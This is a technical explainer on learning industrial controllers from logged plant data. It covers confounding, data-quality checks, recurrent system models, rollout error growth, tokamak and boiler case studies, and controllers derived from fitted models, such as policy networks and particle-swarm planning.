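The boiler warms the tank by 4 °C in each column for the doors, but in the log it appears to cool the tank by 0.8 °C. A controller trained on this log to keep the tank warm would leave the boiler off. Ten more years of the same records would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

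The error can also go the other way. Suppose a plant has equal numbers of quiet and busy hours, and operators use some setting in 90% of the quiet hours and 10% of the busy ones. If quiet hours cause 5 units less wear than busy ones, the setting will seem to reduce wear by 4 units even if it has no effect.

The mathematics shows where batch learning goes wrong. With h for the hidden cause, the transition probabilities that a model learns from the log are

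p(s′ | s, a) = Σₕ p(h | s, a) p(s′ | s, a, h).

A new controller that can't see h gets different ones:

Σₕ p(h | s) p(s′ | s, a, h).

The difference is the weight on h. In the log, "boiler on" is evidence that the doors are open, because the operator looked at them. When a new controller turns the boiler on without information about the doors, its action is not evidence that they are open. In a rollout, the error of treating it as evidence enters at every step.

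Confounding is a different problem from partial observability. If an automatic controller chose the actions using only recorded signals, then given the full history of those signals, its actions carry no further information about h, and the two formulas agree. Batches generated on the Industrial Benchmark with random actions, or with the baseline that steers back to 50, are therefore free of confounding even though the simulator has hidden variables. But the model has to receive everything the controller used. If it receives only the last few measurements, it may lack a PID controller's accumulated error, which then acts as a hidden cause even though the archive contains every reading used to compute it.

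Researchers studying confounded batch reinforcement learning look for extra information that makes the effect of an action identifiable again. The simplest remedy is to record the confounding variable, in this case by using a sensor to log whether the doors are open. One can then compare boiler-on and boiler-off hours separately for open and closed doors, and weight the results by how often each door state occurs. This gives the correct 4 °C, provided the operator sometimes ran the boiler and sometimes left it off in each door state.

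When the hidden cause can't be recovered, an *instrument* may still make it possible to estimate the action's effect. An instrument is a recorded variable that influences the action, is unrelated to the hidden cause and affects the plant only through the action. Suppose one shift leader runs the boiler in 60% of hours and another in 40%, out of habit, and both shifts have the same pattern of deliveries. If the tank's average temperature change is 0.8 °C higher under the first leader, the boiler's effect is 0.8/0.2 = 4 °C. The calculation assumes that the effect is the same in all conditions, which is plausible for a boiler but less so for a setting whose effect depends on load.

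Setpoints can serve as instruments too. The two-stage method that Linköping University teaches first predicts the action from the setpoint alone. It then fits the plant's response to that predicted action, which leaves out the part of the real action that responded to disturbances. The method fails if operators changed the setpoint because of the hidden cause, for example by raising it when they expected a delivery.

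Other methods use *proxies*, which are imperfect signs of the hidden cause. A thermometer near the doors and the gate's delivery schedule might each be too unreliable to replace a door sensor, but together they can be enough if their errors are unrelated and each is strongly enough associated with the doors being open. These conditions are hard to check on a plant because they involve a variable that nobody measured. In sequential problems, past and future observations can sometimes serve as the two proxies.

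If none of this is available, engineers can still work out a range for the true effect. The apparent effect of −0.8 °C is the true effect minus the cooling from open doors times the difference in the share of time they were open with the boiler on and off. If the engineers know only that open doors cool the tank by at most 6 °C and that operators don't run the boiler less when the doors are open, the true effect lies between −0.8 and 5.2 °C, so they can't tell whether the boiler warms the tank. A few interviews with operators could also establish that open doors cool the tank by at least 4 °C and that the share is at least 50 percentage points higher with the boiler on. The true effect would then be at least 1.2 °C, which the log alone can't show.

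### Changes in the plant and gaps in the archive

All of these methods assume that the plant stayed the same while the batch was recorded, which is rarely true over several years. Shardt and Huang, in *Data Quality Assessment for System Identification*, list sensor failures, changes in actuators and the gradual fouling of heat exchangers among the reasons a fitted model may stop applying.

When researchers turned a hand valve on the drain of a real heated tank from 50° to 65°, the effect of steam on the temperature more than doubled. A plant's data historian may not record a change to a hand valve. Their method for finding such changes compares how much the input and output signals fluctuate, without fitting a model first. It placed the ends of three operating periods within about a minute of the actual changes. *Hierarchical Multilabel Segmentation for System Identification Using Historical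 Data* also labels each stretch of records by how informative it is and whether a disturbance was present, though its tests were on simulated systems.

Splitting the records matters because a mixture of several plants can look more informative than any one of them. Mixing records can also undo the benefit of a change of controller. Suppose that engineers at plant A reduced the gain from 0.8 to 0.6 right after an overhaul that had lowered a from 0.9 to 0.8. Then x′ = 0.5x both before the change, since 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, and after it, since 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Someone who assumed that the plant had stayed the same would solve the two equations, get b = 0, and conclude that the action does nothing. Maintenance is a natural time to retune a controller, so this coincidence is less far-fetched than it looks.

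Replacing a sensor causes a similar problem. If a new thermometer reads 2 °C higher than the old one, the log shows a sudden rise in temperature followed by a cut in heating, even though the temperature had not risen and the heating did not need to be cut.

The archive can distort the order of events. To save space, many historians store a reading only when it has changed by more than a set amount, and fill the gaps with straight lines on export. Suppose a tank stays at 60 °C until the boiler starts at 10:20, and reaches 62 °C at 10:30. If the historian stored only the readings at 10:00 and 10:30, the exported line climbs steadily from 10:00, and two thirds of the rise comes before the boiler starts. A model trained on this data could predict that the tank warms before the boiler starts. This compression also removes small movements, which may be the only independent variation in the batch.

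Rare failures are the hardest to learn about. A gas turbine that has started 3,000 times without a failed ignition could still have a failure rate of one in 1,000, because a turbine with that rate has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 starts without a failure. Even this estimate applies only if operators keep starting the turbine the same way. Engineers also tend to delete abnormal periods before fitting a model, as they did with the flooding data from the deethanizer. This is reasonable for a model of normal operation, but it leaves a learned controller with no examples of what it has to avoid.

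### Checks before training

Some of these problems show up in simple statistics. Shardt and Huang measure how informative the data are using the matrix that a least-squares fit has to invert, which is built from past measurements and actions. They take the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and a common upper limit is 10,000. For the plant with u = −0.8x, the ratio is infinite. Adding random jitter to the controller's output, one hundredth as large as the usual variation in x, brings the ratio to about 27,000, still too high. Raising the jitter to one tenth of that variation lowers the ratio to 270.

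A good ratio is not sufficient. In the chemical plant's archive, one temperature loop passed a test of this kind although its input had barely moved, because an outside disturbance was changing the temperature. It failed a further test of whether past actions improved the prediction of the next measurement. Neither test can detect a hidden cause, so the checks on a batch have to include some questions for the people who ran the plant:

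1. Label every entry with the controller version, its settings and whether the loop was in automatic or manual mode. Add the shift if people chose the actions.
2. Predict each action from the recorded history. If the prediction is almost perfect, the batch says little about what other actions would do, however long it is.
3. Find out where the remaining variation in the actions came from. Test signals and unrelated setpoint changes are useful; an operator's unrecorded reasons are a warning.
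4. Count the setpoint changes and controller switches, and compare their size with the noise in the measurements.
5. Compute the eigenvalue ratio for each stretch of records separately, and test whether past actions improve the predictions.
6. Compare the logging interval with the plant's delays, and obtain uncompressed data if the historian still has them.
7. Mark overhauls, recalibrations and replaced sensors, then fit a simple model before and after each one. A clear difference means that the two periods should not be pooled without telling the model which is which.
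8. Count how often each combination of load, weather and action occurs, using separate episodes rather than entries. A thousand consecutive readings of a steady tank amount to roughly one observation.
9. List all trips, alarms and manual interventions, including those in periods that someone has already deleted.

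## Fitting a recurrent model of the plant

Once engineers have a usable batch of data, they can fit a system model to it. The simplest model is a network that predicts the next readings from the current readings and an action. This works badly on many plants because the current readings don't determine what happens next.

### Why one set of readings is not enough

Two runs on the Industrial Benchmark could both have setpoint and gain at 50 and velocity at 60. In the first run, the controller has just raised velocity from 50, one unit per step, and the hidden cycle adds nothing to consumption. The operating cost has risen from 70 to 105, but the consumption reading reflects the costs of five to nine steps ago, which average about 79. In the second run, velocity has been at 60 for a long time, and the hidden cycle is at its most favourable point, which takes 25 off the reading and leaves it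 at 80. The two readings are too close to tell apart given the noise. But consumption in the first run is about to rise by 26 even if the controller does nothing, while in the second run, how it changes depends on shift.

A hidden state can be reconstructed from past readings, such as a log of the last ten velocities. Duell, Weichbrodt and colleagues (2012), in *Recurrent Neural State Estimation in Domains with Long-Term Dependencies*, explain that most methods for doing this rely on a theorem by Takens, according to which enough past readings contain all the information needed. With random disturbances, as in the benchmark's fatigue, the history gives only an estimate. A network could take the whole history as input at once, but the number of inputs soon becomes impractical. Thirty steps of the benchmark's six readings and three actions make 270 inputs, and connecting them to a layer of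 30 neurons takes 8,100 weights. A recurrent network processes the history one step at a time, using the same weights at each step. With 30 neurons it needs 1,170 weights for the same task, however long the history is, and with fewer weights it is less likely to fit the noise in the batch.

In *Modellierung und adaptive Regelung von industriellen Altholz- und Reststoffkesseln mit neuronalen Netzen*, Voith (2025) compared networks with and without memory on a year of records from each of two boilers that burn waste wood. For the smaller boiler, which supplies heat to a few dozen customers, the network without memory estimated the boiler's power from the current fan speeds and the pause between fuel loads, with a median error of 8.48%. A recurrent network that received the past hour of records predicted the power 30 seconds ahead with a median error of 0.60%.

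The gap probably overstates the value of memory. Only the recurrent network received past power readings, and a boiler's power changes little in 30 seconds, so repeating the last reading might have predicted power quite well.

### The equations

The network of Schaefer and colleagues, who used it on the mountain car, is a good one to study because its equations are short. At each step k it has the plant's readings xₖ, the action aₖ and an internal state sₖ, which is a list of numbers, one per neuron. The network updates this state and predicts the next readings x̂ₖ₊₁ as follows:

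sₖ = tanh(A sₖ₋₁ + B xₖ + D aₖ + θ)

x̂ₖ₊₁ = C sₖ

A, B, C and D are matrices of weights, and θ is a list of constant offsets. tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The term A sₖ₋₁ carries the history, because each state is computed from the one before it, back to the start of the window. If a neuron kept 90% of its value at each step and nothing else affected it, about a third of an action's effect on it would remain after ten steps.

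These equations need a measurement at every step, and beyond the present step t there are none. From there on, the network's own prediction takes the place of the measurement:

sₖ = tanh(A sₖ₋₁ + B x̂ₖ + D aₖ + θ) for k > t.

Schaefer and colleagues call this *dynamically consistent overshooting*. The network "overshoots" because it runs past the present, and it is consistent because it uses the same matrices before and after that point. On the mountain car problem, the network received ten past steps and then ran forward for up to 300 more.

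During training, the network receives the recorded actions for both past and future steps, but it has to forecast the future readings. It therefore learns only how the plant responds to actions, so a different controller can be used with it later. Schaefer and colleagues do this in a second stage, with the matrices frozen. If the readings include an outside condition that no action can influence, such as a factory's heat demand, the network has to forecast that too, unless a recorded or assumed course of demand is supplied from outside.

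### Training on many steps at once

Training looks for the weights that minimise

Σₜ Σₖ ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖²,

the squared prediction error, summed over all the steps k in a window and over all the positions t of that window in the batch. The method is *backpropagation through time*. The computer first runs the network forward through the whole window and records the error at each step. It then works backwards from the last step with the chain rule of calculus, computing how much each weight contributed to each error. Because every step uses the same matrices, it adds up the contributions from all of them before adjusting the weights slightly. An error at step 20 therefore also corrects whatever went wrong at step 3 and then travelled forward.

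A simple example shows what this adds to training on one step at a time. Suppose a deviation on the plant shrinks to 0.9 of its size at every step, and the sensor adds random noise with a tenth of the variance of the signal. The best one-step prediction from a single reading then multiplies it by 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, because the noise in the reading doesn't carry over to the next step. This factor is correct for one step, but applied ten times in a row it predicts that 13% of the deviation remains, when the true figure is 35%. Choosing the factor that gives the best forecast ten steps ahead yields 0.89, close to the true 0.9.

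Long windows also have a weakness. The correction is multiplied at every step as it travels backwards, much like the state on its way forward. If the multiplier is 0.5, the correction shrinks to about a billionth of its original size over 30 steps, so the network can't learn that something 30 steps ago mattered. Researchers call this the *vanishing gradient* problem, and it is serious on plants with long delays.

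Duell and colleagues tested it in two ways. In one experiment, a network had to reproduce random numbers after a delay of 60 steps. To find out how much its internal state had retained, they trained a second network to recover the original numbers from that state. The recovered numbers had a correlation of only 0.4 with the true ones. They then added shortcuts from each internal state to the one four steps later, so that information from 60 steps earlier passed through 15 links instead of 60, and the correlation rose to 0.99.

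The second experiment used a simulated gas turbine in which humming responds to the controls at once and emissions respond up to 30 steps later. The plain network did well, with a correlation of 0.988, but the shortcuts cut its prediction error by almost two thirds. Engineers need to know only the longest delay to choose the length of the shortcuts. In both experiments, networks with a lower prediction error on held-back data also had a better internal state. This helps in judging networks on a real plant, where the true state is unknown.

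Most recent work uses gates instead of shortcuts. A *long short-term memory* network (LSTM) or the simpler *gated recurrent unit* (GRU) learns how much of its memory to keep at each step. A cell that keeps 99% of its content per step still has more than half of it after 60 steps. Voith used an LSTM for the boilers, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Control for Hydrogen Diesel Dual-Fuel Engines* (2025) trains a controller on a GRU model of an engine's behaviour and emissions.

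### A model of the Industrial Benchmark

Hein and colleagues fitted their model to the 100,000 random transitions described earlier. They used a design that Duell, Hans and Udluft (2010) introduced in *The Markov Decision Process Extraction Network*. Unlike the network of Schaefer and colleagues, it has separate weights for the past and the future. It predicts only the variables that the reward depends on, which in the benchmark are consumption and fatigue. The future steerings follow from the actions by a known rule, so the network takes them as inputs instead of predicting them.

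One network predicted consumption from 30 steps of history, and another predicted fatigue from 10. Both predicted 50 steps ahead. Hein and colleagues used 70% of the data to adjust the weights and 30% to decide when to stop training, since a network that trains for too long starts to fit the noise. They repeated the training eight times and kept the networks with the lowest error on the 30%.

Hein and colleagues also had to decide whether each network should receive past values of the quantity it predicts. This helped for fatigue, as one would expect, but the consumption forecasts collapsed after a few steps of a rollout. Without past consumption as an input, the error stayed almost constant over the 100 steps they checked. They had seen such feedback effects before in real industrial applications.

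The simulator's equations may explain why the two quantities differ. Consumption depends almost entirely on past steerings and the setpoint, which act through the delayed operating cost and the hidden cycle. Past consumption readings add little except noise, but the network can easily come to rely on them because consumption is similar from one step to the next. In a rollout, the network then takes its own predictions as inputs, and its errors compound. Fatigue depends on two hidden variables that change at random, and only past fatigue readings contain any information about them. Engineers don't have these equations for a real plant, so they would have to compare both versions over long rollouts.

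These data came from random actions, which no operator would allow on a running plant. Hein and colleagues also measured the rollout errors on stretches of the same random batch, so the good results apply to random actions. Even this batch has gaps. At setpoint 100, the best pattern moves shift by 40 units in 12 steps. If the random changes are spread evenly over the permitted range, that is about three and a half times the typical drift in 12 steps, so the batch contains hardly any examples of it. A search on the finished model still found the pattern, so the network had correctly combined what it learned from smaller moves.

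A default controller's records may contain nothing to piece together. A recurrent network fitted to the records that plants A and B share could have a very low validation error and still be wrong about every action the controller never took.

### How errors grow in a rollout

Suppose a deviation on the real plant neither grows nor shrinks, but the model multiplies it by 1.02 at each step. A 2% error would be hard to notice in a one-step test. After 50 steps the model's deviation is 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7 times too large. After 480 steps, which is one day on the heating network, it is more than 13,000 times too large. (In a network that uses tanh, the forecasts would level off long before that, since its internal state can't leave the range from −1 to 1. They would still be wrong.)

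More generally, let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step, and L the largest factor by which it can stretch a difference between two states in one step. Each new error is then at most L times the previous one plus ε, and after H steps the total is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound of this type, from 2018 work by Asadi and colleagues. The outcome depends heavily on L:

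| L | Largest error after 10 steps | Largest error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 ε | 10 ε |
| 1 | 10 ε | 50 ε |
| 1.02 | 11 ε | 85 ε |
| 1.1 | 16 ε | 1,164 ε |

Long rollouts can be useful if deviations die out, as they do in many well-behaved plants, because old errors die out too. But if deviations grow, as humming does in BurnSim at high fuel, a long rollout soon becomes meaningless. The bound also assumes that ε holds throughout the rollout, but engineers can only measure ε on recorded data. The one-step error may be much larger once the rollout has drifted away from those data.

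A one-step test can be misleading, as it was for Voith's boiler model. Shortening the time step from 30 to 5 seconds reduced the median error for oxygen in the flue gas from 1.18% to 0.10%. But the shorter step also made prediction easier, because the signal changes less in 5 seconds, especially after Voith had smoothed the data with a filter that responds over about 30 seconds. When the model ran on its own predictions, the oxygen error rose to 2.85% in ten steps, or 50 seconds. In five-minute rollouts, most forecasts drifted away from the actual values and did not recover. They tended to keep moving in the signal's initial direction. Voith concluded that the models were not fit for control over longer horizons.

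The training may explain much of this. Voith trained the network to predict only one step ahead, whereas Hein and colleagues trained theirs to predict 50. Voith also chose the length of the history by one-step error, which gave only 20 seconds for the smaller boiler. The records may also be part of the problem. In one stretch from the larger boiler, the model wrongly predicted falling temperature and rising steam flow. Voith suspects a change in some property of the fuel, such as moisture, that the model did not receive as an input.

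*Scheduled sampling* is a compromise between the two kinds of training. The network at first receives recorded values at every step, and its own predictions replace more and more of them as training proceeds. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak*, used it for a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Together with three other refinements, it reduced the average error of their LSTM by at least 58.8% for every group of quantities. They also tried a simpler remedy, adding random noise to the inputs during training so that the network gets used to imperfect values. Of all the versions they compared, the one with a particular noise level gave the best forecast of the plasma's elongation but the worst forecast of its current.

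Keeping rollouts short also limits the growth of errors, but on a plant with delays, a short rollout can end before the effects of an action appear. A five-step rollout on the Industrial Benchmark, for instance, would miss most of the delayed operating cost. One can also train a network to output a whole sequence of future readings at once, without feeding its predictions back in, but Wu and colleagues consider this hard to scale to control tasks that last hundreds or thousands of steps. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the available remedies and concludes that several are useful but none eliminates the problem.

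### Full discharges of a real tokamak

The tokamak also provides some of the best evidence on real records. Although it is a research machine, it resembles an industrial plant in that experiments are expensive, physical simulators are slow and imperfect, and decades of logs exist. In *Full Shot Predictions for the DIII-D Tokamak via Deep Recurrent Networks*, Char, Chung and colleagues (2024) used 7,884 discharges, or "shots", from a machine in San Diego that has run since 1986. They divided each shot, which lasts six to eight seconds, into 25-millisecond steps.

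Char and colleagues trained a GRU network on whole shots of up to 225 steps. At each step it receives 37 numbers that describe the plasma and 21 that describe the controls (heating beams, gas, magnetic shaping and so on), together with the controls for the next step, and predicts how the plasma will change. The network is *probabilistic*, meaning that it outputs an expected value and a variance for each quantity. It can therefore represent a quantity that is noisier in some conditions than in others, as consumption is on the Industrial Benchmark. Given only the initial state and the recorded sequence of controls, the trained network could follow the course of most quantities through an entire shot.

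Char and colleagues tested their model more strictly than many others do. Their test set consisted of the most recent 5% of shots, because shots from the same day resemble each other and engineers upgrade the machine over time. Voith, by contrast, shuffled the boiler data before splitting them, so many test samples overlapped with training samples from the same minutes. Char and colleagues also scored how well the model predicted the change since the start of the forecast. Otherwise, short forecasts would score almost perfectly even if the model had learned little, because the plasma hardly changes in 25 milliseconds.

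They then varied one choice at a time:

| Network | One-step error (best = 1) | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, probabilistic | 1.00 | good |
| LSTM, probabilistic | 1.05 | better than the GRU |
| GRU, expected value only | 1.06 | worse than without memory |
| No memory, probabilistic | 1.20 | poor |

This is a fairer test of memory than the boiler comparison, because all four networks received the current state of the plasma. Leaving out memory raised the one-step error by 20%, a much smaller effect than the boiler figures suggest.

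The probabilistic output matters more than the one-step errors indicate. Networks that predicted only an expected value had roughly 20% lower error on the training data but higher error on the test data, a typical sign of overfitting. Their long forecasts were decent at first but then became less accurate than even those of the network with no memory. The ranking of GRU and LSTM also reversed between short and long forecasts. Someone who needs a model for 200-step rollouts should therefore compare candidates over 200 steps.

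Char and colleagues also trained an *ensemble* of four networks with the same design but different random starting weights. The networks' forecasts should agree where data are plentiful but can differ where data are scarce, so their disagreement gives some indication of what the records do not determine. The ensemble's average forecast was also more accurate than a single network's.

They ran 30 rollouts from the same starting point to produce a range of possible futures. The best-scoring method picked one of the four networks at random at each step and drew a value from its predicted distribution. Its 90% ranges were accurate at first but became too wide later in the shot. When they used only the networks' expected values, the ranges were far too narrow. Switching networks at every step has a drawback for safety, because even if two of the four networks predict that Moldovan and Abbeel's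 valve will stay stuck for good, the rollout eventually frees it. Using the same network for a whole rollout avoids this, although it scored slightly worse on the tokamak.

An ensemble can't reveal a hidden cause either. In the example of the factory with open doors, all four networks would learn that the boiler cools the tank, because they are trained on the same log. With enough data, their predictions of this effect would be almost identical.

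### Transformers, compact equations and prior knowledge

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, compare all the steps in a history directly instead of passing a state from one to the next. With enough data, they have outperformed recurrent networks in many fields, but plant records tend to be repetitive. Wu and colleagues had 832 discharges with 1.8 million time steps, all recorded under conventional controllers. Operators often repeat a discharge with the same or similar settings, so the data had little variety for their size. A transformer overfitted them, and the LSTM usually predicted better. Wu and colleagues improved the results further by using the transformer's attention mechanism to weight the steps in the LSTM's history.

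A much smaller model can do better still if its form suits the system. In *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics*, Kaundinya, Zheng and colleagues (2026) modelled a 30 cm silicone arm that moves when air pressure expands its chambers. In theory, the arm's motion should soon settle into a pattern that six variables can describe. They therefore used simple polynomials to fit a *state-space model*, a set of explicit equations for a few state variables. The current camera readings alone lack information about speed, so they also gave the model two earlier ones.

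All the models were trained on about two hours of data from the arm. The polynomial model had 6,924 parameters and took 5 minutes to fit. A recurrent network with 4.8 million parameters took 13 hours, and a transformer with 1.7 million took 100 hours. On 50 new sequences of random pressures, the polynomial model had the lowest average error and the transformer did worse than the recurrent network. Networks with only a short memory sometimes diverged. On the real arm, a controller trained on the polynomial model followed its targets with 40% less error than the best controller trained on a network.

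These figures may not carry over to a process plant. The theory requires the arm's vibrations to die out faster than the controls change, which held in these tests but would have to be checked for any other system. The data were also ideal, with 400 random combinations of pressures, each held for 20 seconds until the arm had settled. On a column that takes 12 hours to settle, the same programme would take 200 days. Kaundinya and colleagues point out that the networks had far less data than they usually need.

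Engineers can also build what they already know into a neural network. Bielski, Eismont and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Guided Learning of Temporal Dynamics and its Application to Gas Turbines*, worked with a small commercial turbine that supplies about 3 kW of electricity. They had no measurements from inside the machine, so they could not set up physical equations for it. An LSTM trained on just two recorded runs got both the steady levels and the transitions wrong. But they did know that the turbine's power either stays constant, rises at one fixed rate or falls at another. So they added a penalty to the training error:

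total error = prediction error + λ × (distance from the nearest permitted rate).

If the permitted rates were −4, 0 and +4 watts per second, a forecast that climbed by 3 watts per second would incur a penalty for being 1 watt per second away from the nearest permitted rate. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty reduced the prediction error by up to 40%.

Other hybrids go further and use physical equations for the part of the plant that engineers understand, such as the heat balance of a tank, while a network learns the rest. Their main advantage for batch learning is that the equations can add information missing from the records. In the example of plants A and B, knowing that more heating can't lower the temperature rules out every model with a negative b. That knowledge wouldn't distinguish plant A from plant B, but calculating b from physics would. If an equation is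 wrong, however, it introduces errors into the model.

### Beyond the recorded range

Whichever of these choices is made, the model still has no data on conditions the plant has never been in. Wu and colleagues tested extrapolation by training on discharges with plasma currents of 300 to 600 kiloamperes and then predicting discharges at 700. In the example they show, the predicted current fell short by 152.6 kiloamperes and never reached 700. The model's forecasts of the plasma's shape and position were much better, so a model can extrapolate well for one quantity and badly for another in the same run.

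Adding two to four discharges at 700 kiloamperes to the training data cut the model's error in the current by 90%. With six, the model did almost as well as with all 67 available. A handful of these discharges helped the model more than hundreds at other currents, but collecting them required operating the machine at 700 kiloamperes.

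## Deriving a controller from the fitted model

A fitted system model predicts the results of a series of actions, but a controller still has to choose the actions. Engineers mainly build this controller in one of two ways. They can train a second network, the policy, by running it on the model and adjusting its weights until the predicted return stops rising. Or they can skip the policy and have a computer search for good actions on the model each time the plant needs a new action.

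### Training a policy network through the model

The Recurrent Control Neural Network of Schaefer and colleagues is their recurrent plant model with a small policy network attached. The model's matrices A, B, C and D stay frozen. At each step k of a rollout, the policy network receives

pₖ = A sₖ₋₁ + B xₖ,

which combines the model's previous internal state with the latest readings, and computes the action

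aₖ = f(F tanh(E pₖ + b)).

E and F are weight matrices, b is a list of offsets, and f keeps the action within its permitted range. The policy needs no memory because pₖ already contains the history.

The rollout works as it did during fitting, except that from the present onwards the actions come from the policy instead of the records. A fixed formula turns each prediction into a reward. Training adjusts only E, F and b to maximise the sum of these rewards over rollouts that start from the same records Schaefer and colleagues used to fit the model.

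The policy is also trained by backpropagation through time, but with the reward in place of the prediction error. The computer traces the reward at, say, step 20 back through the predicted readings and the model's internal states to each earlier action, and from there to the policy's weights. An action at step 3 therefore gets credit for fuel it saves at step 20, if the model has learned the connection.

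For a plant with one variable, the calculation takes a few lines. Plant A from the earlier example follows x′ = 0.9x + 0.5u. Let the policy be u = −kx, the starting deviation 1, and the cost the sum of x² over the next two steps. With m = 0.9 − 0.5k, the deviation is m after one step and m² after two, so

cost = m² + m⁴.

The old controller had k = 0.8, which gives m = 0.5 and a cost of about 0.31. The slope of the cost with respect to k is (2m + 4m³) × (−0.5) = −0.75, so training raises k until it reaches 1.8, where m = 0 and a deviation disappears in one step.

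But the records also fit a model with a = −0.3 and b = −1. This model predicts the same cost for the old controller, but its slope is +1.5, so training lowers k and stops at 0.3. On the real plant A, each deviation would then shrink to 75% of its size per step instead of 50%. On plant B, which has the same records, it would not shrink at all. So records can show exactly how well the old controller performs without showing whether to raise or lower k.

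The mountain car data did not have this problem, because half the actions in them were random. The trained policy drove the car up the hill in 104 steps, matching the best result Schaefer and colleagues found by manual tuning. Driving at full power in the direction of travel takes 125 steps, and prioritised sweeping, the algorithm they had used to collect the data, needed 144. In the simplified version, the trained policy took 21 steps, again matching manual tuning.

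The rollouts had to be long enough to include at least one goal state, because training cannot improve the controller when every reward is zero. That took 300 steps in the standard version and 50 in the simplified one.

### Searching for actions at every step

*Reinforcement Learning with Particle Swarm Optimization Policy (PSO-P)* (Hein, Hentschel and colleagues, 2016) introduced PSO-P, which plans on the model instead of using a policy network. It searches for a good sequence of actions, applies the first one and then plans again.

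On the Industrial Benchmark, a plan for 50 steps and three steerings is a list of 150 numbers. Hein and colleagues started each search with 100 random plans, called particles. The computer runs every plan on the model, adds up the discounted rewards, and then changes the plans. In the standard form of the method, each particle moves through the space of possible plans with a velocity that follows the rule

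new velocity = w × old velocity + c₁r₁ × (own best − position) + c₂r₂ × (swarm's best − position),

where w, c₁ and c₂ are constants and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each plan thus drifts towards the best version of itself so far and towards the best plan that any particle has found. After 100 rounds, the computer has tried 10,000 plans, or half a million model steps. The controller applies the first action of the best plan, waits for the next measurement, discards the other 49 actions and starts a new search.

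Control engineers call this scheme *model predictive control*. The tests on the deethanizer and at Air Products both served to fit linear models for such controllers. With a linear model and a simple objective function, a computer can find the best plan quickly and reliably. With a neural network model, the predicted return can have many separate peaks, and a search that only climbs uphill may stop at a low one. A swarm searches from many starting points and needs no gradients, so it also works if the reward has jumps. In *Particle Swarm Optimization for Model Predictive Control in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Hein, Hentschel and colleagues (2018) describe PSO-P as following the strategy of nonlinear model predictive control.

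### Results on the Industrial Benchmark

In 2017, Hein and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same fitted model and ten runs of each:

| | Average reward per step | Range over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Search at every step (PSO-P) | −159.84 | −160.15 to −159.63 |
| Trained policy network | −167.01 | −172.61 to −162.89 |
| Ceiling, with the future known | −145.49 | |

A third method, which learns action values from the records, came last with −170.66. The ceiling came from running the search on the simulator itself, with its random numbers fixed in advance. No real controller could have access to those numbers, so part of the remaining gap of about 14 is unavoidable.

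The search did better at eight of the ten setpoints, and more than three quarters of its overall lead comes from the three lowest. At setpoint 10 it scored −87.83, against −110.16 for the trained network. The network was ahead at setpoints 60 and 70, by about 3 and 9 points. The search's overall lead may be due to the fact that it treats each situation separately, whereas a single small network has to cover all the setpoints, so training may make it worse at some to make it better at others.

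The ten policy networks had similar training errors, but their true rewards differed by almost 10 points between the best and the worst. Hein and colleagues conclude that the method is rather sensitive to the model's prediction errors. Each policy network had about 800 weights, and many different settings of these can produce nearly the same return on the model. Training ends at one of them, partly by chance. A policy whose return comes from a mistake in the model looks as good as one whose return comes from accurate predictions until both run on the real system.

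All ten runs of the search used the same model and differed only in where the particles started. The narrow range of results therefore shows that the swarm finds similar plans each time, but not how much the reward would change with another model fitted to the same records.

Training several policies and combining them can reduce the risk of a bad policy. Duell and Udluft, in *Ensembles for Continuous Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 25 policies on a simulated gas turbine and found that longer training did not make poor policies any less likely. They then had all 25 propose an action and chose the one with the most other proposals close to it. All the combined policies performed reliably on the turbine. Averaging the proposals also worked in their tests, though it could fail on a plant where half the policies steer one way around a danger and half the other. Their policies came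 from a method without a system model, but the same vote would work for policies trained on a system model. It would not help if all the policies had learned the same error.

### Choosing between them

Speed is the clearest difference. PSO-P took just under 8 seconds to choose one action on 96 parallel processors, or almost 13 minutes of processor time. That would be fast enough for the heating network, where a step lasts three minutes, but far too slow for a tokamak with steps of 25 milliseconds. A trained network of this size needs only about 800 multiplications per action once the plant model has updated its state, so it can run on modest hardware.

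The trained network also moved the steerings more smoothly. In the examples Hein and colleagues show for setpoint 100, its movements followed a very regular pattern, but shift did not swing with the best period of 24 steps. Velocity swung in time with shift, possibly because the two outputs share weights. Only the search found the right cycle for shift, but its movements were less regular because every search begins with random plans. More particles and more rounds would make them smoother but take more computing time. Irregular movements would also wear a real valve, and neither method would avoid this unless the reward included wear.

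Whether the search copes better with an imperfect model depends on the problem. It did better on the Industrial Benchmark but worse in cart-pole balancing, another standard test, in which a controller pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) compares eight methods given the same 10,000 recorded transitions, using a penalty for which lower is better. The search had by far the lowest penalty on the fitted model, 1.25, but 4.20 on the true simulator. A conventional linear controller designed from the same data had 2.23 on the model and 3.01 on the simulator.

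The search optimises every action for the model, so it can exploit model errors that a simpler controller can't. The cart-pole reward probably makes this worse, because it jumps at fixed limits on the pole's angle and the cart's position. A plan that stays just inside a limit in the model can easily end up outside it on the real system.

### Policies that engineers can read

An engineer can't easily check 800 weights, and a search has no fixed rule to check. Hein and several colleagues at Siemens therefore looked for policies short enough to read.

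The first type of policy uses *fuzzy rules*, such as "if the pole leans to the right and is falling to the right, push hard to the right". Each rule has a centre and a width for every input, and it gets more weight the closer the plant's state is to its centre. The action is a weighted average of the rules' outputs. With D inputs and C rules, the policy has (2D + 1) × C + 1 parameters, or 19 for a cart-pole policy with four inputs and two rules. A particle swarm can tune these parameters by testing candidate policies on the model.

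If the policy may use 30 steps of history, the Industrial Benchmark has 180 inputs, and two rules would need 723 parameters for each steering. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2018), in *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming*, reduced the number of inputs by running PSO-P on the model and ranking the inputs by how informative they were about the actions PSO-P chose. This is a good use for PSO-P even where it is too slow to control the plant, because the ranking doesn't have to be done in real time.

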